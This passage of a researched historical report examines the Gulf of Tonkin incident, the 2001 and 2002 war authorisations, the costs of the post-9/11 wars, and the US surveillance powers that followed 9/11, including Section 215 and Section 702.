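Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, wrote a reply for the release, NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that no attack had occurred on 4 August but disputed the charge that NSA staff had skewed the intelligence or kept it from the administration. Hanyok (2006) answered him point by point in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*.

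Giles argued that the strikes were based mainly on eyewitness accounts. He quoted McNamara telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor", but the transcript shows that Senator Stuart Symington said this and McNamara agreed. Sharp's telephone calls on the day are better evidence than testimony given four years later, and they support Hanyok.

Giles and Hanyok also disagreed about the purpose of the chronology. Giles said it was an internal history, never meant for decision-makers. Hanyok cited an August 1964 memorandum requesting a joint review by the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which makes Giles's claim hard to believe.

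The original Vietnamese text of the supposed battle report is missing, as is San Miguel's translation of the message about the comrades. Giles suggested that the agency had destroyed them under its normal rules for raw intercepts. Hanyok replied that the missing papers were numbered reports and their attachments, a type of record that survives for other messages from the same week. The absence of these papers is suspicious, but nobody has shown that anyone removed them deliberately.

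Giles is more convincing when he says that the agency did pass on some of its doubts. Its widely distributed summary of 5 August acknowledged that the boats named in the original warning had probably not taken part. Johnson also knew of the wording about comrades, since he wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him it could mean either two boats or two men. Hanyok rightly objects that this advice was wrong, but Johnson had still been told about the discrepancy. Hanyok's original claim that officials received only the intelligence supporting an attack therefore goes too far.

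The motive remains unsettled. Hanyok believes that NSA staff sincerely thought the attack had happened, wanted to support the Navy's account and explained away whatever did not fit. He found no order to do so and no proof that the White House had pressed them. The U.S. Naval Institute says he found that somebody had falsified intercepts, but Hanyok wrote that nobody had manufactured any. He argues that staff used real messages selectively, and his case is convincing for the summaries and the chronology.

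### Did McNamara and Johnson deceive Congress?

The administration deceived Congress about the South Vietnamese raids. On 3 August McNamara told Johnson privately that there was "no question" the raids had a bearing on the first attack. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson had explained the connection to another adviser less than an hour before he and McNamara discussed what to tell congressional leaders. Yet on 6 August, when Senator Wayne Morse asked about a link, McNamara told senators that the Navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese actions and was not even aware of them. The destroyers had in fact received instructions on 3 August to keep clear of the raiders.

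It is much less certain that they knew the second attack had not happened. H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, accused both men in his 1997 book *Dereliction of Duty* of using a questionable report to deceive the public and improve Johnson's chances of election. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that officials knew the Navy's information was bad but had orders to pass on facts without comment, because Johnson disliked uncertainty. Johnson said within days that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish".

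But Johnson made that joke after the strikes, so it is poor evidence of what he believed when he ordered them. McNamara had delayed the aircraft to get confirmation, and on 6 August he complained through an aide that the NSA's summary was not good enough for his purposes. He might have done the same to build a case if he had known the attack was invented. The simpler reading is that on 4 August both men believed the attack had happened, wanted to believe it, and stopped asking once they had an answer they could use. They then presented it to Congress with more confidence than they had in private.

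### Cause of the war, or occasion?

The United States was preparing to widen the war well before August. It already had about 16,000 military advisers in South Vietnam. In March, Johnson approved planning for open military pressure on the North, and by June his planners had a list of 98 possible bombing targets. That month William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, drafted the resolution to cover all of South-East Asia, but Johnson shelved it because he was running for election in November as the moderate candidate.

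But the election then gave Johnson a reason to retaliate. His Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, wanted tougher action against the North, and Johnson could not easily ignore an attack on American ships. One limited air strike let him look both firm and restrained. Goldwater approved of it by telephone that night. In his message asking for the resolution, reprinted in U.S. Congress' *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia* (1964), Johnson also cited the coming "3 months of political campaigning" as a reason to pass it, so that hostile nations would not mistake the contest for disunity.

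Escalation did not follow quickly, which suggests that the incident did not cause the war. On 9 September, the Joint Chiefs were still divided over what to do next, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting, White House, Washington, September 9, 1964, 11 a.m* (1964). Nine days later, the crews of two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for wreckage while they prepared a strike. The searchers found nothing, not even an oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate.

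The September false alarm is the closest this case comes to a controlled comparison. Johnson had the same kind of report from the same waters, and he now had authority from Congress, yet he held back. Part of the reason may be that he no longer needed an incident to obtain the resolution. The search may also have mattered, because it allowed time for the doubters to be proved right. Investigators would also need time to attribute an AI incident.

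Sustained bombing of the North began only after communist forces attacked an American base at Pleiku in February 1965, and large American ground forces followed. By then Johnson had won the election and South Vietnam's government was in serious trouble, which probably explains the timing better than the events in the Gulf of Tonkin do. Hanyok points out that Johnson could also have tied a resolution to later attacks that undoubtedly took place, such as the November 1964 attack on the Bien Hoa air base or the bombing of American officers' quarters in Saigon that Christmas Eve.

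The supposed attack was therefore more an opportunity to escalate than the cause of escalation. It still did lasting damage, because it led Congress to approve a war before there was one to debate. Legislators in August 1964 thought they were backing a president who had answered an attack on the high seas with a single raid. If he had asked for their approval in early 1965, when bombing and ground troops were in prospect, they would have had to consider what they were agreeing to, though they might still have agreed.

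### What Congress had signed

On 7 August the House passed the resolution 416 to 0 after forty minutes of debate, and the Senate passed it 88 to 2 after nine hours, according to Kenworthy's *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege* in *The New York Times*. Only Morse and Ernest Gruening of Alaska voted against it. Johnson signed it on 10 August.

The resolution's wording went far beyond the events in the Gulf, and Johnson compared it to a grandmother's nightshirt because it covered everything. The draft that Secretary of State Dean Rusk read out on 4 August referred to repelling "unprovoked" attacks on American forces. Congress approved "all necessary measures" to repel any armed attack and to prevent further aggression. A separate clause, quoted in Alpha History's *The US Congress' Gulf of Tonkin Resolution (1964)*, let the president use armed force to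 help any state covered by the South-East Asian defence treaty, including South Vietnam. The authority had no fixed end date. It would lapse when the president decided the region was secure, or sooner if Congress voted to end it.

Johnson relied on the resolution for each later expansion of the war, which at its height involved more than half a million American troops. Senator William Fulbright, who had steered the resolution through the Senate, reopened the matter with hearings in February 1968. McNamara told Fulbright's committee that the signals intelligence was "unimpeachable". The NSA's chronology was selective, yet many senators who saw it were still unconvinced, and the argument moved from whether the war was wise to whether the administration had been honest about how it began.

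Congress repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in January 1971, too late to undo the commitment. President Richard Nixon claimed that his powers as commander-in-chief were enough to continue the war, and American forces fought for two more years.

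## Why did 9/11 lead to wars in Afghanistan and Iraq?

There was no doubt that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had happened, unlike the attack reported in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964. Al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist network, killed 2,977 people. Twenty-six days later, American aircraft began bombing Afghanistan, where bin Laden lived. That war followed fairly directly from who the attackers were and who sheltered them. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 needs more explanation, because Iraq's government had played no part in the attacks.

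### The ultimatum to the Taliban

On the afternoon of the attacks, President George W. Bush told his advisers that the country was at war, and CIA director George Tenet said the early signs all pointed to al-Qaeda. On television that evening, Bush promised to make no distinction between terrorists and those who harboured them. That promise put him on course for war with the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and let al-Qaeda run training camps there.

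According to *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, officials had spent the summer drafting a presidential directive on al-Qaeda. After the attacks, they expanded it into a directive for a global war on terrorism, with the old draft as an annex. But the armed forces had no plan ready for eliminating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, so Bush's advisers worked on one at Camp David the weekend after the attacks. CIA director George Tenet proposed sending agency teams to work with Afghan warlords, and the military's preliminary plan now included the possible use of ground troops.

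The United States also needed help from Pakistan, Afghanistan's neighbour. On 13 September the State Department gave Pakistani officials seven demands, including landing rights, intelligence and an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban. Bush's advisers had agreed that if Pakistan refused, it too would be at risk. President Pervez Musharraf accepted all seven the same day.

The State Department proposed giving the Taliban 24 to 48 hours to hand over bin Laden and his deputies and close the camps, but did not expect them to comply. Pakistan's intelligence chief took the demands to Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, and described Omar's response as "not negative on all these points", but officials in Washington still thought Omar was unlikely to give bin Laden up.

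Bush made the demands public on 20 September in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001). The Taliban had to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, all other terrorists and their supporters, close the camps permanently and let Americans inspect them, and free their foreign prisoners. Bush ruled out negotiation. The Taliban refused the next day, as Ross (2001) reported in *Bush warns Taliban to turn over bin Laden or else*. Officials believed at the time that 6,566 people had died in the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Vows Firm 'Justice,' Lists Demands to Taliban*, but the true number was less than half that.

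A government that issues an ultimatum expecting a refusal is partly preparing its allies and its public for war. No regime could have been sure of finding every al-Qaeda supporter, but the Taliban could have tried to surrender bin Laden, the main demand, and did not. The bombing began on 7 October, Kabul fell in mid-November, and Hamid Karzai became head of an interim government on 22 December. Bin Laden escaped, and American troops stayed until 2021.

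### What Congress authorised on 14 September

The sixty-word operative clause of the 2001 AUMF lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any country, group or individual that "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the 9/11 attacks, or that sheltered the people responsible. Its stated purpose is to prevent future terrorism against the United States "by such nations, organizations or persons". Every target must therefore have some link to 9/11, but the president decides who has one. The clause names no enemy or country and has no end date.

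Congress had refused the White House's request for power to pre-empt all future terrorism, so its members could believe they had passed a narrow law. They had little time to examine it. According to the Congressional Research Service, party leaders negotiated the text directly with the White House and bypassed the committees, which is why no committee report explains what Congress meant. The Senate voted on a Friday morning and agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed the law by several days. The House rejected a motion to require the president to report every 60 days on his use of the authority.

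Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader at the time of the vote, wrote in 2005 that the administration had made one more request minutes before it. The administration wanted to add "in the United States" after "appropriate force", which he thought would have given the president sweeping powers at home, possibly against American citizens. Daschle refused. The official record of the debate does not mention the exchange.

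Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against the resolution in either chamber. She asked the House to "step back for a moment" so that events did not spiral out of control, according to the transcript in Avoice's *Statement Opposing the Authorization for Use of Military Force*. She did not oppose pursuing the attackers, but she objected that Congress was handing the president a blank cheque, though she conceded that he could wage war even without the resolution. In remarks that Common Dreams (2013) reprinted, she also quoted Senator Wayne Morse's warning against the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and said she feared Congress was repeating that mistake. Critics called her unpatriotic, and she received death threats.

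### Iraq in the first ten days

Iraq was an old enemy of the United States. The Gulf War of 1991 had left its dictator, Saddam Hussein, in power, and the two countries spent the next decade in conflict over weapons inspections and the no-fly zones that American aircraft patrolled. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023), a survey of twenty years of scholarship, describes a consensus in both parties during the 1990s that he had to be removed. The Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 made his removal official American policy, and Congress passed no such law for Iran or North Korea. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who became Bush's defence secretary and deputy defence secretary, had both signed open letters calling for regime change in Iraq.

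Even so, Bush had come into office opposed to nation-building. In the summer of 2001, General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, asked to do more planning for Iraq, and Bush told him the time was not right.

On the afternoon of 9/11, Rumsfeld said his instinct was to hit Saddam as well as bin Laden, according to notes taken at the time. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, recalled Bush telling him the next evening to find out whether Saddam was involved. Clarke's office reported on 18 September that it had found no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks. It also noted that bin Laden resented Saddam's secular regime.

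Wolfowitz continued to press his case in a memo of 17 September, arguing that if there was even a 10 percent chance that Saddam was behind 9/11, eliminating that threat should have the highest priority. He put the odds at far more than 10 percent, partly because of a theory that Iraq was behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. An official who reasons this way needs hardly any evidence, because intelligence agencies can seldom come close to ruling out a hostile state's involvement within a week.

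Bush was not persuaded. He later said that he had decided on the morning of 15 September not to invade Iraq, and on 20 September he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that Iraq was not the immediate problem. He did order the Pentagon to be ready in case Iraq acted against American interests. But at first his government resisted the urge to attack an old enemy.

### The fear of a second attack

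Over the following months, officials became much more afraid of further attacks. In a September 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes how Bush's team became preoccupied with terrorists using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He worries more broadly that AI may now bring such weapons within terrorists' reach.

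In October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", and they seemed to show that terrorists were already using a biological weapon in the United States. Years after the Iraq war began, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government biodefense researcher.

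The CIA also discovered that before 9/11 bin Laden had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Bin Laden had claimed to have material for a bomb, and Mahmood had shown him a sketch of how to build one. Bin Laden's claim was almost certainly false, but in November 2001 he told a journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

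Smallpox was a worse prospect than anthrax because it spreads from person to person. In June 2001, former senior officials had taken part in Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on American cities, and had failed to contain the outbreak. Iraq's scientists had worked on camelpox, a related virus. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion judged that this work had been a substitute for smallpox research, according to the notes to "Risks of Action and Inaction", a chapter of *War and Decision* by Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official who backed the war. Their judgement makes it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had the smallpox virus, but does not show that it did.

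Bergen thinks officials would have been more sceptical if they had known the history of such attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had trained scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 attack on the crowded Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people. Bergen is right about what terrorists could make, but the difficulty of making these weapons could also be an argument for attacking a state, because a group that cannot build a weapon might get one from a government. Bush's officials called this combination of terrorists, hostile states and weapons of mass destruction a "nexus" and decided that Iraq fitted it best.

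### The weapons intelligence and the vote of October 2002

Planning for an invasion of Iraq was under way by late 2001. Rumsfeld's early instructions to Franks covered setting up and paying for a provisional Iraqi government, according to declassified records at the National Security Archive. On 29 January 2002 Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil", and three days later Franks briefed Rumsfeld on the latest version of the invasion plan.

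The public case for invading Iraq was that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. Both claims were false, which Bergen blames on dishonest defectors and the faulty assumptions of American policymakers.

Most officials probably believed that Iraq had some weapons. Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years, and few analysts, even in countries that opposed the war, realised he had stopped producing weapons. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, said in October 2002 that all American intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. But officials could believe that Saddam had weapons without believing that he would give them to terrorists, and the evidence for a partnership with al-Qaeda had been weak since Clarke's memo. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that senior officials had shown little interest in the details of Iraq's weapons programmes, and he doubted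 that the weapons were the main cause of the war.

In October 2002, Congress gave Bush the authority he wanted by passing the *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (2002), which let him defend the country against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026). About 97 percent of Republicans in Congress voted for it, but only 43 percent of Democrats did. Thirteen months earlier, Lee had cast the only vote against the first authorization. Either the fear of opposing the president had faded or many Democrats found the case for this war weaker, and we can't tell which from the vote.

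In September 2002 Bush went to the United Nations and demanded that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors. Historians disagree about whether he meant it. Melvyn Leffler argues that Bush was still undecided that autumn and chose war only in January 2003, after Iraq had failed to comply fully. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, before it formally decided on war. Much of the evidence in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* favours Mazarr, including the fact that the administration hardly debated whether invading was wise.

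The long build-up to the Iraq war suggests that extra time helps governments avoid striking the wrong target only if officials are willing to let the evidence change their minds. Johnson held back after the false alarm of September 1964, when a search found no wreckage. Bush had eighteen months and inspectors in Iraq, but his administration set such a high standard for success that the inspections were almost bound to fail.

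### Why Iraq?

Fear is the explanation closest to the administration's own. Leffler and the political scientist Robert Jervis argue that after 9/11 Bush's team could no longer tolerate risks it had previously lived with. Bush wrote in his memoirs that America might have been able to manage Saddam before the attacks. Fear explains the timing of the Iraq war well but the choice of Iraq less well, since North Korea had a more advanced weapons programme and Iran sponsored terrorism more actively. Leffler also relies heavily on interviews with former officials, who have reason to say they entered an unpopular war reluctantly.

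In *Why Did Bush Go to War in Iraq*, Butt (2019) argues that 9/11 had humiliated the United States and that it invaded Iraq to demonstrate its power and deter other challengers. In his view, Iraq's weakness made it an attractive target. He rejects explanations based on fear of Iraqi weapons, the promotion of democracy, or pressure from the oil and Israel lobbies. Some of the best evidence for his argument comes from Rumsfeld, who said on 9/11 that the United States needed to bomb something other than Afghanistan to prove that "we're, you know, big and strong". Soon afterwards, he suggested to Bush striking first somewhere like South America or Southeast Asia.

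The two reviewers of Butt's argument in *Article Review Forum 110* (introduced by Rovner, 2019) are not fully convinced. Richard Hanania finds it plausible but points out that Butt has no direct proof. Butt quotes, among others, a newspaper columnist and Henry Kissinger, neither of whom served in the administration. Hanania suggests that officials may have wanted to show strength without admitting it to themselves, which would explain the lack of documents but make the theory very hard to test. He is more persuasive when he disputes Butt's claim that Al Gore, the Democrat who lost the 2000 election, would have felt the same pressure for war. The party split in the 2002 vote suggests that it mattered who was president.

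Other scholars stress ideology. Neoconservatives, who wanted to use American power to spread democracy, held more than twenty senior posts under Bush, and Wolfowitz was the best known of them. Andrew Flibbert argues that they persuaded colleagues to link Iraq to terrorism. But most historians do not count Bush, Cheney or Rumsfeld as neoconservatives. Hanania notes that Bush stressed democracy heavily only after the war had begun and the claims about weapons had collapsed. Senior officials also took little interest in governing Iraq. According to Zalmay Khalilzad, who had been the administration's main representative there, only the head of the occupation could recall a meeting at which they decided to disband the Iraqi army.

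The evidence for oil as a motive is weaker. Bush's order of 17 September 2001 mentioned possibly occupying Iraq's oil fields, but any plan for fighting in Iraq would have had to deal with them. Some scholars list oil among several reasons for the United States to seek dominance in the region, which is a more plausible explanation than oil alone.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The decade of hostility and the existing policy of regime change explain why the United States attacked Iraq, and the fear and anger after 9/11 explain why it attacked when it did. Few analysts dispute that the invasion would have been almost inconceivable without the attacks. Jeremy Pressman, the other reviewer, suggests that domestic pressure was already pushing the United States towards war and that an international event triggered it. His view is very close to Kingdon's account of a policy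 window, with Wolfowitz and his allies as the people who had a proposal ready.

### How the 2001 law outgrew its purpose

Successive presidents have interpreted the 2001 AUMF to cover "associated forces" and "successor entities" of al-Qaeda, although neither phrase appears in the law. The clearest example is Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001 and grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which formed only after the American invasion. Bomboy cites a Brown University study that had found by 2021 that presidents had acted under the law in at least 22 countries. They used it for air strikes in Libya, Syria and Yemen and for operations against the Abu Sayyaf group in the Philippines.

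Presidents also used the AUMF to justify holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, and Bush relied on it for electronic surveillance. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted that the AUMF authorised the detention of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, but ruled that he must have a chance to contest his detention before a neutral decision-maker. In 2006 the court struck down the military tribunals that Bush had created for detainees. These rulings restrained what presidents could do to prisoners but did not decide where presidents could fight.

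Congress has found it easier to repeal the authorisations it no longer needs. It repealed both the 2002 Iraq authorisation and the 1991 Gulf War authorisation in the annual defence bill, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Congress had not repealed a war authorisation since the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in 1971, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*. The House first voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019. The repeal effort gained momentum after Trump cited the law, which authorised war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq, as his authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

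The 2001 AUMF was still in force in September 2026. In December 2025, Representatives Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal it. They complained in *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars*, published by Jayapal's office, that presidents had used the law against groups with little or no connection to the attackers. The bill has stalled. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, which covers 2025, cites the law as a legal basis for operations in Iraq and Syria and for strikes on two Islamic State sites in Nigeria on Christmas Day.

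Repeal might achieve less than its supporters hope. The same White House report also lists Iraq, Syria and Nigeria among the places where the United States used force under the president's own constitutional powers. It cites only those powers for the strikes on Iran, on the Houthis in Yemen and on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Lee conceded in 2001 that a president could wage war without the resolution, and presidents now routinely claim that they can.

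### What the wars cost

The most widely cited estimates of deaths in the post-9/11 wars come from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. Its September 2026 overview, *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars*, estimates that 905,000 to 940,000 people had been killed directly by the violence as of 2023. This includes soldiers, militants and at least 408,749 to 432,093 civilians, mainly in Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen. For Iraq alone, Bergen gives about 200,000 civilian deaths and 4,418 American military deaths, so more American service members died there than people died on 9/11.

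The financial cost through 2021 was more than $8 trillion, spent or committed. Savell (2026) explains in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* that this includes caring for veterans over the next several decades, so the government has not yet paid all of it.

The project also estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths, from causes such as hunger, disease and the loss of hospitals and clean water. Nobody counted these deaths, and Afghanistan and Iraq lacked the reliable pre-war records needed to calculate how many more people died than would have died in peacetime. In *How Death Outlives War*, Savell instead multiplied the direct toll by four, the average number of indirect deaths per direct death in a 2008 study of recent conflicts.

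Savell acknowledges the weakness of this method. The 2008 study found three to fifteen indirect deaths per direct death in most conflicts, and later researchers have concluded that no single ratio suits every war. Savell thinks a lower ratio may be right for Iraq and a higher one for Afghanistan and Yemen. But the United Nations estimate she cites for Yemen implies a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, though she warns that UN figures can be serious underestimates. The table applies different ratios to the same number of direct deaths.

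| Indirect deaths per direct death | Origin of the ratio | Indirect deaths it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Survey of Iraqi households, 2003–2011 | About 450,000 to 470,000 |
| 1.5 | UN estimate for Yemen | About 1.4 million |
| 4 | Average that Savell uses | 3.6 to 3.8 million |
| 15 | Top of the range in the 2008 study | 13.6 to 14.1 million |

The usual total of 4.5 to 4.7 million direct and indirect deaths is less precise than it looks, because about four-fifths of it comes from one assumed ratio. The estimate of indirect deaths is therefore useful mainly for its order of magnitude.

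The whole total also cannot be attributed to American decisions. Savell deliberately does not divide the blame among the warring parties, or separate the effects of war from those of drought, sanctions and Taliban misrule. Some of the fighting in Syria and Yemen might have happened without 9/11. But the direct toll does not depend on the ratio of indirect to direct deaths, and it is roughly 300 times the 2,977 people killed in the attacks. The civilians among those direct deaths number about 140 times the victims of 9/11.

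## Which surveillance powers followed 9/11, and which remain?

After 9/11, the US government gained new surveillance powers, some from a law Congress passed within seven weeks and others from orders President Bush signed in secret. By December 2026, the legal authority for the two most disputed powers had expired, but the government was still using one of them.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft of the Patriot Act on 19 September 2001 and wanted it passed within days. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it before the vote with a text closer to what the administration wanted. The final bill passed the House by 357 votes to 66 on 24 October, the day after it was introduced, and the Senate by 98 to 1 the next day. Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. The anthrax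 letters had closed many congressional offices by then, and probably few members had read the whole text.

Officials could write such a long law so quickly because much of it came from earlier proposals that had failed. In 2000 the Clinton administration had asked for power to record whom people contacted over the Internet, as investigators already could for telephones. The same year, a House committee approved stricter rules on money laundering, but the full House never voted on them. A 1999 bill on methamphetamine would have let police search a home and tell the owner only afterwards, but its sponsors dropped that part. All these ideas became law in the PATRIOT Act, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Investigators still used the secret searches mainly in drug cases. In the 2013 fiscal year, only 51 of about 11,000 requests for these warrants or for extensions of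 them concerned terrorism.

Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, and others insisted on sunset clauses, which the administration had not wanted. Under these clauses, sixteen surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. They included "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records. Secret searches and the wider use of national security letters had no end date. The FBI uses these letters to demand certain records without asking a judge. It made about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and more than 47,000 in 2005, and the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2007 that agents had often broken the rules.

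The sunset clauses gave Congress time for a calmer debate, after which it made fourteen of the sixteen temporary provisions permanent in March 2006. The other two, roving wiretaps and Section 215, kept an expiry date.

### How the NSA came to collect Americans' phone records

On 4 October 2001, three weeks before Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without warrants and to collect phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Bush renewed his authorisation every 30 to 45 days until 2006.

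The programme then moved under Section 215, although the section's text had little to do with it. A 1998 law had let the FBI obtain records about suspected foreign agents from airlines, hotels, and vehicle-hire and storage companies. Section 215 extended this to any "tangible things" held by anyone, and removed the requirement for evidence against the person the records described. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, accepted that Section 215 also covered nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The court renewed its permission about every ninety days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013.

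Before NSA analysts could search the records for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. Analysts could then look up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps, or "hops". If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach a million numbers at the third hop. Real contacts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but most of the people whose numbers were reached would still have had no link to terrorism.

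On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Journalists had reported on the bulk collection years earlier, as *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out. This time they had the order itself, and the government confirmed that the programme existed.

Senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with members from both parties, to investigate. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, because the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them and the law let only the FBI obtain records. The board also thought "relevant" lost its meaning if it covered every call in the country. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins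 Cook, disagreed with the majority about the law.

The government's defenders argued that Congress had approved the programme by twice postponing the expiry of Section 215. PCLOB rejected this, partly because citizens cannot hold their representatives to account for an interpretation that nobody could find in the law's text. Some lawmakers had received classified briefings, but they could not discuss them in open debate. A sunset clause does little good if most of the legislators voting on renewal do not know how the government uses the power.

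### Did the phone records stop any attacks?

In 2013, intelligence officials told Congress that the phone records and Section 702, which covers foreigners' communications, had together contributed to 54 counterterrorism cases. The oversight board found that only twelve of these involved the phone records, and it examined each of the twelve.

The best-known case was that of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA found him when he emailed an address in Pakistan that it was monitoring under Section 702. The phone records then supplied a number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man.

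The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted in 2013 of sending about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He had not planned an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

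Intelligence officials defended the bulk collection of phone records by citing Khalid al-Mihdhar, a 9/11 hijacker who had phoned a house in Yemen from San Diego while the NSA was monitoring the house. They said that bulk records would have shown that he was in the United States. But the CIA already knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and it had failed to make sure that the FBI could look for him. The NSA could also have asked for the records of calls to one suspicious number without collecting everyone else's.

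Officials also valued the records for ruling out American connections to foreign plots, which saved investigators time. The board accepted that this was useful but doubted that it justified collecting the whole country's records. It also found that the programme mostly duplicated the FBI's own work instead of producing leads the FBI could not get by other means. This weakens the objection that seven years is too short to judge a tool meant for rare attacks.

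### The reform of 2015 and the lapse of 2020

A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. The provision expired at the end of that month, and on 2 June President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived it in a narrower form. Under the act, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two hops of a suspect's number.

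Even under the narrower version, the NSA collected more than 434 million call records in 2018, including duplicates, from orders aimed at 11 targets. That year it deleted all the records it had gathered since 2015, because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. The oversight board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million in four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have, which led to one investigation.

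Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 after Congress failed to agree on wider privacy reforms. The FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun, and the 1998 rules on hotels, airlines and similar businesses came back into force. In June, Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy asked whether the government was secretly claiming that the president could continue surveillance without a statute. They had received no answer by September, according to a letter from campaign groups that Common Dreams (2020) reported. Bush had claimed such a power in 2001, so the question was reasonable.

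### How Section 702 works

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that created the surveillance court. Section 702 replaced the other main part of Bush's secret programme, the warrantless interception of calls and emails, which *The New York Times* revealed in December 2005.

Under the ordinary FISA rules, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removed that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence each year send the court a certification with their rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what intelligence agencies collect. The judges approve the rules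 but not the individual targets. The agencies can then order American communications companies to hand over a target's messages.

The target can be any foreigner abroad whose communications may contain foreign intelligence, not only a suspected terrorist. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites official figures that put the number of targets at an estimated 349,823 in 2025. That April, the court also approved a certification for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

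The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but if an American emails a target, the agencies collect that email too, which they call incidental collection. FBI agents can then search the database for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Civil liberties groups call this a "backdoor search" because agents would need a warrant to intercept the same messages directly.

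The FBI has misused these searches. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2024 Congress required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval and write down their reasons before searching for an American. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212-212 tie.

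The FBI's official count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9 percent of the searches officials reviewed complied with the rules. However, the Brennan Center's Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI had not tracked or audited searches made by one of its methods, so the count and the compliance rate both omit them.

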